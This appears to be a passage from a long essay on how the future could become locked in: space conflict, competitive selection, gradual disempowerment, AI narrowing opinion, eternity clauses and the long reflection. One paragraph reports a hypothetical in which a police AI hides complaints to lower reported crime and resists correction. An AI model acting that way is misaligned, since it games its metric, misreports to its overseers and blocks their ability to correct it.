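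The same technology would help attackers, though. One kilogram moving at 90% of the speed of light carries as much energy as 28 million tonnes of TNT. Defenders at the nearest star would see the launch less than six months before the projectile arrived. An attacker who wanted to use the star system would gain little by wrecking it, but one who only wanted to eliminate a rival might. An attacker might also be able to send a hostile program to a telescope that accepts instructions from home.

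Nobody has fought over a star system, so the case for defence dominance comes from physics and guesswork about weapons. Even if defenders would have the advantage, secure borders would protect a settlement only from outsiders, and its people could still change their minds or overthrow their government.

### Decay without rivals

A power that had defeated every competitor might still collapse on its own. Hanson asks in *Will World Government Rot?* whether global government would resemble an open industry, which keeps innovating, or a large computer program, which decays. As programmers add features over the years, the program's parts come to depend on one another in so many ways that every change is expensive, and its owners usually end up replacing it. Laws become tangled in a similar way. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones, although they don't seem to fail more often.

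This is a good reason to doubt that the yearly risk of collapse would keep halving, as escape velocity requires. Another is that premodern states faced rising risk as they aged. But a decaying government may last if there is nobody to replace it, and Hanson himself lists a well-entrenched global tyranny among the risks of world government. Renewal is also possible without competition. The emperor Justinian had lawyers reorganise and simplify Roman law in the sixth century, and capable AI could presumably do the same for a constitution or a program much more often.

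Hanson's worry about world government depends on how competent it would be. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that a world government of any existing kind "probably wouldn't last long". He is more worried about futarchy, his own proposal for a system in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy with the goal of preserving itself for as long as possible might be very good at preventing rivals from arising. No country has tried futarchy, so its competence is conjecture, but the same worry would apply to any form of government that AI made much more capable.

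### What the estimates rest on

MacAskill gives one of the few numerical estimates. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, and he expects most of that reduction to come from something other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how spread out the possible outcomes are, as the average squared distance from their mean.

Before the contest between states A and B described earlier, outcomes worth 100, 70, 40 and 10 are equally likely, and their variance is 1,125. Whichever state wins, the variance falls by 20%, to 900. MacAskill therefore expects this century to settle more of the future's value than that contest would.

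His figure is a one-third reduction in expected variance, which is different from a one-in-three chance of lock-in. If the alternative was no change at all, a one-in-three chance of an event that removed all the variance would produce that reduction, but so would an event that was certain to happen and removed only a third of the variance. The figure is therefore compatible with a small chance of permanent dictatorship and a large chance of several less complete changes.

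MacAskill bases the number on forecasts and his own judgement, not on a model. He cites Metaculus forecasts that put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He thinks it more likely than not that advanced AI would then cause explosive technological and industrial growth. He also thinks it fairly likely that power would become concentrated, that extensive control over the future would become possible, and that somebody would try to exert it. He says he is not confident that the events he describes will occur.

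An estimate built from a chain of judgements like this is very sensitive to each one. If a lock-in required five steps and each had an 80% chance, given the ones before, the whole chain would have a 33% chance. At 60% each, the chance would fall to 8%. MacAskill describes several routes, including some that need no global ruler, so the chance of any single route understates the total. But most of the routes depend on AGI and rapid growth, so those could all fail together.

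Karnofsky thinks lock-in is a serious possibility, but he says he is "far from confident" in his reasoning about it and gives no probability. Purely as an example, he asks readers to imagine three equally likely futures: one locked in deliberately, one that follows predictably from unrestrained competition, and one that stays open.

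## Lock-in that nobody chooses

Even if nobody seeks lock-in, choices that people make for other reasons could narrow the range of possible futures. Competition might fill the galaxy with one kind of being, people might lose influence over the institutions that serve them, or AI might make everyone's opinions more alike.

### Selection without a ruler

Karnofsky describes a future of "predictable competitive dynamics", in which the hardest-working and most aggressive competitors fill the galaxy, although no government has chosen that result. He imagines digital beings that control everything in their surroundings except one another and might do little but compete for resources.

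Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) point out in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* that competition has often overridden what people wanted. They think it has shaped history more than deliberate planning has. Farming societies could feed more people, so they gradually displaced those that kept foraging. When Japan took up guns again after 1853, it also had to adopt Western customs and institutions that conflicted with its elite's values.

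Digital people could make this pressure much stronger. Clarke and Whittlestone trace the idea to Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* and Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em*. If digital workers cost $1 an hour to run and earn $20, their owners gain by making more copies, and the extra workers push wages down to about $1. A worker who then spends a tenth of her time on music earns 90 cents for each hour she runs, and can't pay for her own hardware. As Karnofsky understands Hanson's view, nearly everyone alive would end up working almost all the time.

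Small differences in growth rates would matter even while wages were high. If one group doubled every year, and another grew 1.9-fold because it spent more on leisure, the first could start as one person in a million and make up half the population after about 270 years.

Biological people need a minimum of well-being to survive and keep competing, which limits how bad a purely competitive world could be for them. Clarke and Whittlestone warn that digital people might have no such minimum. They could edit their preferences to become ever more productive, until little that we value was left.

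This reasoning is convincing about behaviour but less so about values. A patient being who loved music could work as hard as one who loved work, then build concert halls once the competition ended. Competition also makes only some features of the future predictable. A forager who knew that the most productive societies would win could perhaps have predicted larger populations, but not parliaments or pianos.

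If competition was always going to win, its victory would not be a lock-in under the uncertainty definition, because the outcome was never in doubt. The lock-in would be the loss of the last good chance to coordinate, if there was one. Karnofsky suggests that this century might determine whether the future is one of deliberate lock-in, competition or true dynamism. He adds that true dynamism might need to be protected by rules that enforce diversity and even some randomness.

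AI could help people resist competitive pressure. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest that AI systems might be better than people at making credible commitments, which would reduce the need for arms races. An AI that questioned its users' reasoning, as Socrates did, might also help them correct moral mistakes before they made irreversible decisions. But greater control over the future would be good only if the people who had it used it well.

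AI could also take that control away. In one of the survey's examples, a police force uses AI trained to reduce reported crime. At first reported crime falls and policing seems to be improving, so the force trains fewer officers. Later the system starts hiding complaints to lower the figure further, and it resists correction because an accurate count would register as failure. By then the force may be unable to manage without it.

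### Losing influence step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation without any sudden advance in AI or any plot by machines. Economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well, partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because they depend on human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook how much this dependence matters because they have never seen a world without it.

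In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers receive about 60% of national income. Businesses rely on customers having money, which most have because somebody needs their work. If AI became cheaper and better than human workers, companies that kept human staff would lose business to those that didn't. People might also stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would make them easier to replace.

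Suppose labour's share of income fell from 60% to 6% while the economy grew 20-fold. Workers' total pay would double, but their share of income would be a tenth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, as distinct from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. If the economy grew only fivefold, workers' total pay would halve, and AI companies might also bid up the price of land and energy. Welfare payments or income from company shares could make up the loss, but people would then depend on owning shares or on whoever controlled the welfare payments.

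Culture has had a similar safeguard, because a creed that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such a creed. Kulveit and colleagues give an early, mostly harmless example of a cultural pattern that machines help to sustain. In 2023 users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot encountered a moody and sometimes hostile character called Sydney. They posted their conversations online, and these posts became training data for later models. Other companies' models could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

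Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which gives them a reason to educate citizens and listen to them. States funded mainly by oil have less reason to do so. If AI produced most taxable wealth and ran the police and the courts, every state might become like these oil states. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to write the laws, interpret them and carry them out.

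Kulveit and colleagues argue that when one of these systems corrects another, the correction may only move the problem. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the government for their living, and the government would no longer need their taxes. The companies could also use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco firms did for decades. All this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

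If people lost power, the loss might be permanent, because they would need power to win it back. Much else could still change, since AI-run companies and states might go on competing.

Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that institutions treat people well partly because they need them, but it is less clear that institutions would stop if that need ended. Pensioners do little paid work, yet pensions are among the largest items in the budgets of rich democracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. But pensioners have working relatives, and Norway still taxes its workers, so neither case shows what would happen if hardly anyone's work was needed. Both cases do suggest that people would be safer with secure political rights in place before their labour lost its value.

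Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of this kind include feedback that increases the danger but none that limits it. People act on what they expect, so if enough customers believe that a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of AI could likewise cause a major social conflict, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before the most advanced systems arrive. He expects the spread of AI to branch, reverse or change suddenly as people organise for and against it.

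Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that companies and states gain so much from AI that they will use their growing power to overcome it. They don't estimate how strong either side would be. So far, local campaigns have stopped some data centres, while the largest companies have kept increasing their investment. Timing also matters, because a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. Jedlička gives good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but a conflict over AI could also end with most people losing their influence.

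### Governments that notice too late

Governments might fail to react in time because they are busy with more visible problems. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that AI systems designed to attract attention would give dramatic crises priority over slow dangers. Governments would move experts from prevention to emergencies. With fewer people able to judge the AI's advice, they would delegate more decisions to it, and it might go on applying values people gave it decades earlier.

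Sahoo models this with the equation

*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ(1 − *δD*ₜ − *α*).

Here *C* is people's capacity to question AI decisions, and *D* is the share of decisions they delegate. *δ* is the yearly loss from delegation, set at 8%, and *α* is a further 9% loss in years when people don't use their capacity. If they delegate everything, about 6% of their capacity is left after 15 years. Sahoo finds that people reach a point of no return after 15 to 20 years with these values, or 8 to 50 years with others, and that ordinary safeguards only delay it.

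The model is weak evidence that the loss would be irreversible, because it contains no way to rebuild capacity. *C* can only fall or stay the same, whatever parameter values one chooses. If training new experts restored 5% of the original capacity each year, *C* would settle at about 29% instead of falling towards zero.

The supporting data are no better. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86% of the budget to 52%. Those figures imply a total budget of about $175 billion, but the government spent more than $6 trillion in 2024. Even correct figures would show only that human politicians neglect prevention, which they did long before AI could advise them.

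### When a chatbot repeats its users

AI could also limit which futures are possible by making people's beliefs less varied. Developers train chatbots on what people write and prefer, the chatbots influence their users, and developers then train new versions on what those users write. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop entrenches existing beliefs, including false ones.

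In their mathematical model, a group of people tries to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes imperfect measurements and consults an AI, which combines everyone's reported beliefs and sends back the result. People treat this result as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own views. They therefore count the same evidence twice, report their updated beliefs to the AI, and count that evidence again in the next round.

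If there are *N* − 1 people, the AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, then every round trip multiplies the influence of old evidence by

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂.

Below 1, the echoes fade and the group approaches the truth. Above 1, old evidence gains weight faster than new measurements arrive, so the group grows ever more confident in an estimate partly shaped by early accidents. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough to exceed 1.

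How easily that condition is met depends on how much weight the AI gives each person in a large group. If it gave all 100 people a combined weight of 1, so that λ₁ was 0.01, the loop would pass the threshold only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. In the model, a group also counts as having locked in a false belief if it settles even slightly away from the truth.

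The researchers then used a small language model to simulate both 100 people and the adviser they consulted. The simulated people debated four topics from Reddit, such as whether population decline would benefit future generations. On every topic, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the adviser and gave them no new evidence, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly real people would change their minds.

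For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They sorted the ideas in users' messages into a tree, with broad subjects dividing into narrower ones, and calculated diversity as

*D* = 1 − log(average of *T*/*T*ᵤᵥ) / log *T*.

*T* is the number of concepts in the tree, and *T*ᵤᵥ is the number in the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen ideas. If the tree held a million concepts and every pair shared a branch of 1,000, *D* would be 0.5. If all the ideas were unrelated, *D* would be 1.

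The diversity of ideas about morality, politics and religion fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards each of the three times a new version replaced an old one. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for other differences between them, updates appeared to reduce diversity on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

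Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why diversity dropped. Other changes around the same dates could have affected what people wrote. What people ask about is also different from what they believe. Someone who asks ten questions about abortion may be more open to changing her mind than someone who asks one question about each of ten subjects.

Other research is mixed as well. Experiments have found that writing with an opinionated chatbot can shift people's views. But studies of social media recommendations, the closest older comparison, disagree about whether these recommendations create echo chambers. AI can also loosen a fixed belief. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues found that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

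### Training AI on moral change

An AI that learned only today's values might help preserve today's moral mistakes. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to have AI learn from how values change. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and used it to train two language models for each of nine centuries. The models stood in for people of their time, and the researchers measured the models' values on 19 scales.

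A second AI goes through the centuries in order. It has to keep up with changing values, predict later ones, and interact with the simulated people without holding back their moral development. In this last task, the AI and the simulated people influence each other, as a chatbot and its users do.

Forecasting helped only sometimes. In one set of results for the interaction task, an AI that only followed current values scored 36.7, one that made a simple forecast scored 36.5, and one that made a more elaborate forecast scored 39.0. The researchers call their results exploratory. More than 99% of the documents are in English, and the simulated people poorly reflect the values of their own centuries.

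A deeper problem is that *ProgressGym* counts similarity to later centuries as progress. If people had become crueller over the past eight hundred years, an AI that encouraged cruelty would have scored well. The method might help AI keep up with moral change, but we can't use it to judge whether a change is an improvement.

### From months to centuries

A year of chatbot conversations can provide evidence that AI is narrowing opinion, but very little evidence about whether the effect would last for centuries. In the late 1970s, three television networks drew about nine tenths of America's evening audience. Cable television and the internet soon divided that audience, although someone measuring what Americans watched in the 1970s might have expected a permanently uniform culture.

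Even in the model by Qiu and colleagues, lock-in lasts only while people keep trusting the AI. If every round trip multiplied the influence of old evidence by 1.1, that influence would grow about 13,800-fold in 100 round trips. If people then became more sceptical and the factor fell to 0.9, about 90 more round trips would undo that growth. For the false belief to last for centuries, something would have to keep trust high, such as the disappearance of independent sources or a government that controlled every major AI system.

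A temporary narrowing of opinion could still do lasting damage if it came at the wrong time. Suppose most people relied on similar AI advice during the twenty years in which they decided who would own other star systems, or which values a world government should uphold. Opinions might later become as varied as ever, but by then it could be too late to change those decisions.

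## Whether anything should be made permanent

Some future decisions, such as who may settle other stars, could be impossible to reverse. People might have to make them before they know what a good future would be like. They would then have to decide how much of their own outlook to impose on everyone who comes later.

### Permanent mistakes

In March 1861 the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment meant to keep the remaining slave states in the Union. It would have forbidden any later amendment that let Congress abolish slavery in the states. War broke out the next month, before enough states had ratified the amendment, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery.

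In interviews collected in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill points out that many defenders of slavery were sincere. Aristotle was brilliant and cared about ethics, yet he accepted slavery because he thought some people could not live well without it. MacAskill infers that we probably hold views our descendants will find just as appalling. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he also notes that many utopias since Plato's *Republic* now look like dystopias.

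Making many beliefs permanent is risky, even if each is fairly reliable. If a permanent constitution contained ten moral principles, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten were right would be about 35%. A society that could amend its constitution might start with the same mistakes, but it could correct them.

One weakness of this argument is that we judge Aristotle by modern values, so modern values are bound to look better than his. Values may change without improving. But anyone who believes that also has little reason to make today's values permanent.

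### What might need to last

Values that can improve can also get worse. Finnveden and colleagues suggest in their Forethought essay that people might want to make some basic human rights permanent, so that no later government could bring back slavery. People might also want a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation, since a single lapse could be fatal. If lock-in is possible, an open society that does nothing to protect itself may eventually fall to someone who wants to close it.

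Advanced AI could make stability necessary for ordinary safety too. If it made wars and revolutions ten times as frequent, a person who lived for 80 years would live through as many of them as would otherwise happen in 800 years.

Permanent rights still need definitions, which may not suit a changed world. If people fixed "one person, one vote" before anyone could copy minds, they might hand power to whoever could afford the most copies. A weapons ban is simpler, but a world that had permanently given up nuclear explosives might one day need them to deflect an asteroid.

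### Protecting openness

Ord's guiding principle is to minimise lock-in, which means keeping as many options open as possible. But some options would close off many others, and deliberate extinction would close off all of them. In a passage that MichaelA quotes, Ord therefore considers making permanent only the commitment to minimise all other lock-in.

*What is existential security?* quotes Ord's call for lasting safeguards that make it "almost impossible to fail". But Ord uses "lock-in" to mean that change is almost impossible, so a world with such safeguards would be partly locked in. He accepts this and argues that a few fixed constraints can prevent a much larger loss of options. He would still prefer commitments that are very hard to overturn, such as rules that can be changed only after a long delay or by a large majority, to ones that nobody could ever overturn.

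Finnveden and colleagues suggest making an institution stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Loyal AI systems could protect the voting procedure from coups, invasions and fraud, then carry out whatever the voters chose.

A delay could help separate lasting opinions from passing ones. Suppose a change must win three elections in a row. If a panic gives a bad proposal a 20% chance of winning each time, it has a 0.8% chance of winning all three. A proposal with steady support and a 90% chance each time has a 73% chance of winning all three. But the rule would do nothing against a prejudice that lasted for generations, as support for slavery did.

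The procedure might also be unjust. The citizens of ancient Athens voted on most important questions, but women, slaves and foreign residents could not. Machines that protected Athenian democracy perfectly would have protected that exclusion for as long as the existing voters wanted it. Somebody also has to judge whether a vote was fair, and whether people changed their minds by reflecting or because a machine manipulated them.

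### Germany's eternity clause

West Germany's founders had seen a large majority destroy a democracy. In 1933 parliament voted by more than two thirds for the law that gave Hitler his powers, after the police had arrested Communist members or driven them into hiding. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution since 1949, requires two thirds of both houses for any amendment. Article 79(3) forbids even that majority to change the division of the country into states, the states' role in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law.

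Germany's eternity clause binds parliament more firmly than it binds the people. The Federal Constitutional Court explains in *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009) that the people, in adopting the constitution, gave their representatives no mandate to change the principles the clause protects. Article 146 lets the German people replace the Basic Law with a constitution they freely adopt. The court has left open whether a new constitution would have to respect human dignity, freedom and equality.

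In practice, the court decides what the clause means. The Lisbon case was about a treaty that gave more power to the European Union. In its *Judgment of 30 June 2009*, the court held that Germany could not transfer so much power that its own parliament had too little left to decide. It named criminal law, the use of force, taxes and spending, social policy, and cultural matters such as schools and religion as especially sensitive. Article 79(3) mentions none of these. The court also held that no other German court may find a violation of the country's constitutional identity, its term for this protected core. Schönberger (2009), in *Lisbon*, observes that the court's argument rests essentially on its interpretation of Article 79(3).

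Flexible interpretation has advantages. In 1983 the court used human dignity to help derive a right to control one's personal data, which hardly anyone in 1949 could have had in mind. But it also makes the clause's meaning depend on who the judges are. They serve twelve years, and each house chooses half of them, normally by a two-thirds majority. A movement that kept such majorities in both houses for twelve years could choose the entire court, although the clause exists to restrain majorities of that size.

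The protected principles have lasted for 77 years, while parliament has amended other parts of the German constitution more than sixty times. This is modest evidence that a country can fix a few principles and still adapt. But no large majority has seriously tried to abolish German democracy since 1949, so we don't know whether the clause would stop one. An AI interpreter that never retired would be harder to capture through appointments, but if it misread "dignity" at the start, no new judge would replace it and correct the mistake.

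### A long reflection

Ord's plan for humanity has three phases. People first reduce the risk of catastrophe to a low level and keep it there. They then work out what is worth aiming for, in a "long reflection", and pursue it on a grand scale only after that. Ord suggests the reflection might take centuries or more, and Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes other proposals that range from thousands to millions of years.

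MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. AI systems could supply arguments, but people would make the judgements, at least at first. He thinks it would be reckless to tell AI to work out what is right and then do it. Ord adds that most of life would carry on as usual, and that people could take a large irreversible step once they were confident enough about it.

Hanson objects that irreversible change usually comes from many small choices rather than one large decision. Over a few decades, these choices add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. He thinks the controls needed to prevent this for centuries would be much more intrusive than a ban on nuclear war and would deserve the name "world government". People would get used to a static world and come to approve of it. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it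 for ever.

In reply to a similar worry, MichaelA says that people would have to avoid only actions that might be major, irreversible mistakes. That would cover launching a spacecraft to another galaxy, but it helps less with gradual disempowerment, in which no single step looks irreversible. To prevent gradual disempowerment, a government would have to regulate everyday decisions about work and AI. Hanson's objection is therefore strong if the reflection has to keep nearly all of society's options open, but weaker if it only delays a few dramatic acts.

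Participants in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion, argued that even a permanent reflection would be better than destruction by AI. Hanson wrote there that he would prefer an unrestrained world of emulated minds to an eternal reflection.

Another problem, Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, is that people could not make the world safe without first making some of the decisions they were supposed to reflect on. Ending the risk of nuclear war, for example, might require a global government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Enhancing people's intelligence so that they could reason better would change human nature before anyone had decided whether to change it. *Long reflection* raises the related objection that reducing risk conflicts with keeping options open too often for the two to be separate stages.

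Stocker also doubts that everyone would wait. If the first group to explore the galaxy stood to gain a great deal, some group would have reason to leave early, and others might leave even earlier to get ahead of it. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could maintain the reflection.

Delay is also risky. If civilisation faced a one-in-1,000 chance of destruction each century, and settling space would remove that danger, waiting 10,000 years to settle it would mean about a 10% chance of destruction. MacAskill regards 10,000 years as almost nothing beside a future of billions of years, and it is only 0.001% of one billion years, but this comparison leaves out the risk during the wait.

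People alive during the reflection would also make sacrifices for benefits they might never see. About 60 million people die each year, so if a ban delayed great extensions of lifespan by a century, some six billion people might die who could have lived much longer. The ban might not be necessary, but Stocker points out that extending lives is the kind of change the reflection is meant to examine. AI might shorten the process to days, though people would then have to trust machines with judgements that MacAskill wants to leave to humans.

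Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, also objects that if careful people who are willing to change their minds end up in charge of the future, they will already have avoided most of the worst outcomes. The greater danger, he argues, is that something goes wrong before they are in charge, and a plan for what they should do next does little to prevent that.

### Viatopia

MacAskill now prefers the broader idea of "viatopia", an intermediate society that is on track for a future close to the best possible one. A long reflection is one form it could take. He compares a society aiming for viatopia to lost hikers who don't know where to go but know they should climb to higher ground.

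MacAskill borrows the idea of primary goods, things people want whatever else they want, from the philosopher John Rawls. For a society, these might include wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help a society choose well, such as open debate and enough stability to stop anyone from easily overturning the arrangement.

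These goods conflict. Faster AI development might bring wealth and cures sooner, but slower development might reduce the risk of catastrophe. MacAskill criticises people who solve problems one at a time for having no way to make that choice, but he cannot make it using his own list, which he calls provisional, without specifying how much each good matters. It is also hard to tell whether a society is on track for the best future when nobody knows what that future is.

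### Powers with an end date

Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the Earth belongs to the living. That happens to be about how long national constitutions have typically lasted. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill applies the idea to major new laws and institutions, which would end unless people voted to renew them. Digital minds might think a hundred times as fast as ours, in which case 20 calendar years would feel to them like 2,000. He therefore suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computing.

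One successful precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought them into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project because the first terms were temporary.

MacAskill also thinks a short pause could lead to a longer one. A leading country might stop developing its most advanced AI for a month, then extend the pause if its leaders needed more time. Similarly, a constitutional convention might spend a month writing a constitution that would last only a year. One reader warned that opponents would see a short pause as the start of an indefinite one. Another objected that a series of increasingly longer-lasting constitutions could gradually lead to lock-in.

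An expiry date also does little if renewal becomes routine. Britain brought back income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure, and Parliament still renews it every year. But an expiry date can still lead to change. The original US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and Congress banned it from the first day it could. However, expiry dates would also make good protections vulnerable every time they came up for renewal.

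Slower AI development would give people more time for these decisions. MacAskill suggests that a country far ahead of its rivals could slow down without being overtaken, but such a lead might also let it dominate everyone else. He would therefore prefer the leader to be a coalition of democracies, a global project, or one country that divides power among several companies. He expects many of his proposals to prove misguided or even harmful.

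### Rules for space

MacAskill worries that a country or company with a temporary lead could claim resources in space and outgrow its rivals without fighting them. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. The Outer Space Treaty does not make clear which private uses of space resources it forbids, and the United States is permissive towards private extraction.

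He suggests delaying large claims, and perhaps requiring international agreement before anyone leaves the solar system to acquire resources. Limits need not apply until the space economy reached 1% of Earth's. Governments might accept such terms now because they think rapid expansion into space is very unlikely in the next few decades.

Enforcement is the main weakness of such an agreement. A spacecraft that escaped at close to the speed of light might be impossible to catch, so one violation could defeat the agreement. To stop that from happening, someone would have to monitor everyone capable of a launch, and whoever did so might gain the dominance the rules were supposed to prevent.

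People could instead agree now on who will own what. MacAskill once imagined giving each of ten billion people an equal share of the universe and letting them trade. That would prevent a scramble, but it would also fix the claims of everyone alive at the time, before people had decided whether later generations or digital minds should have a share.

### Whether careful people would agree

How much people should make permanent depends partly on whether those who start with very different moral views would eventually reach the same conclusions through reflection. If they would, the best policy is to protect the conditions for reflection and fix little else. It would matter less who led, provided they kept thinking and let others do the same. A long delay would also be more worthwhile, because it would probably lead to an answer nearly everyone would come to accept. MacAskill hopes that well-informed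 people with plenty of time would converge, and says that if they didn't, he would be more doubtful that there was a correct answer.

Stocker doubts that reflection would lead people to agree, citing the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some good ways of life exclude one another. No city could fully combine the broad political participation valued in Athens with the discipline and military service valued in Sparta. If people's views do not converge, more reflection may clarify their disagreement without ending it. They would then have a stronger reason to agree on a lasting division of resources, so that different groups could live by different values. MacAskill suggests that part of civilisation might pursue art and human flourishing while other parts pursued pure bliss.

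Suppose three groups each have an equal chance of winning everything, and each values a share of resources at the square root of its size. A one-in-three chance of the whole is then worth 0.33 to each group, but a guaranteed third is worth 0.58, so all three would prefer to divide the resources. A group that valued every extra galaxy as much as the first would gain nothing from division. Division would also be unacceptable to anyone who thought another group would use its share to torture people, so the groups would still need some common rules.

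Agreement would be strong evidence only if people reached it independently. Ten billion people with the same AI adviser might agree because it had persuaded them all. Stocker also suspects that philosophers in a long reflection would defend the society that supported them, much as Aristotle defended slavery. Having several societies reflect separately would be a better test, but each would meanwhile need protection from the others.
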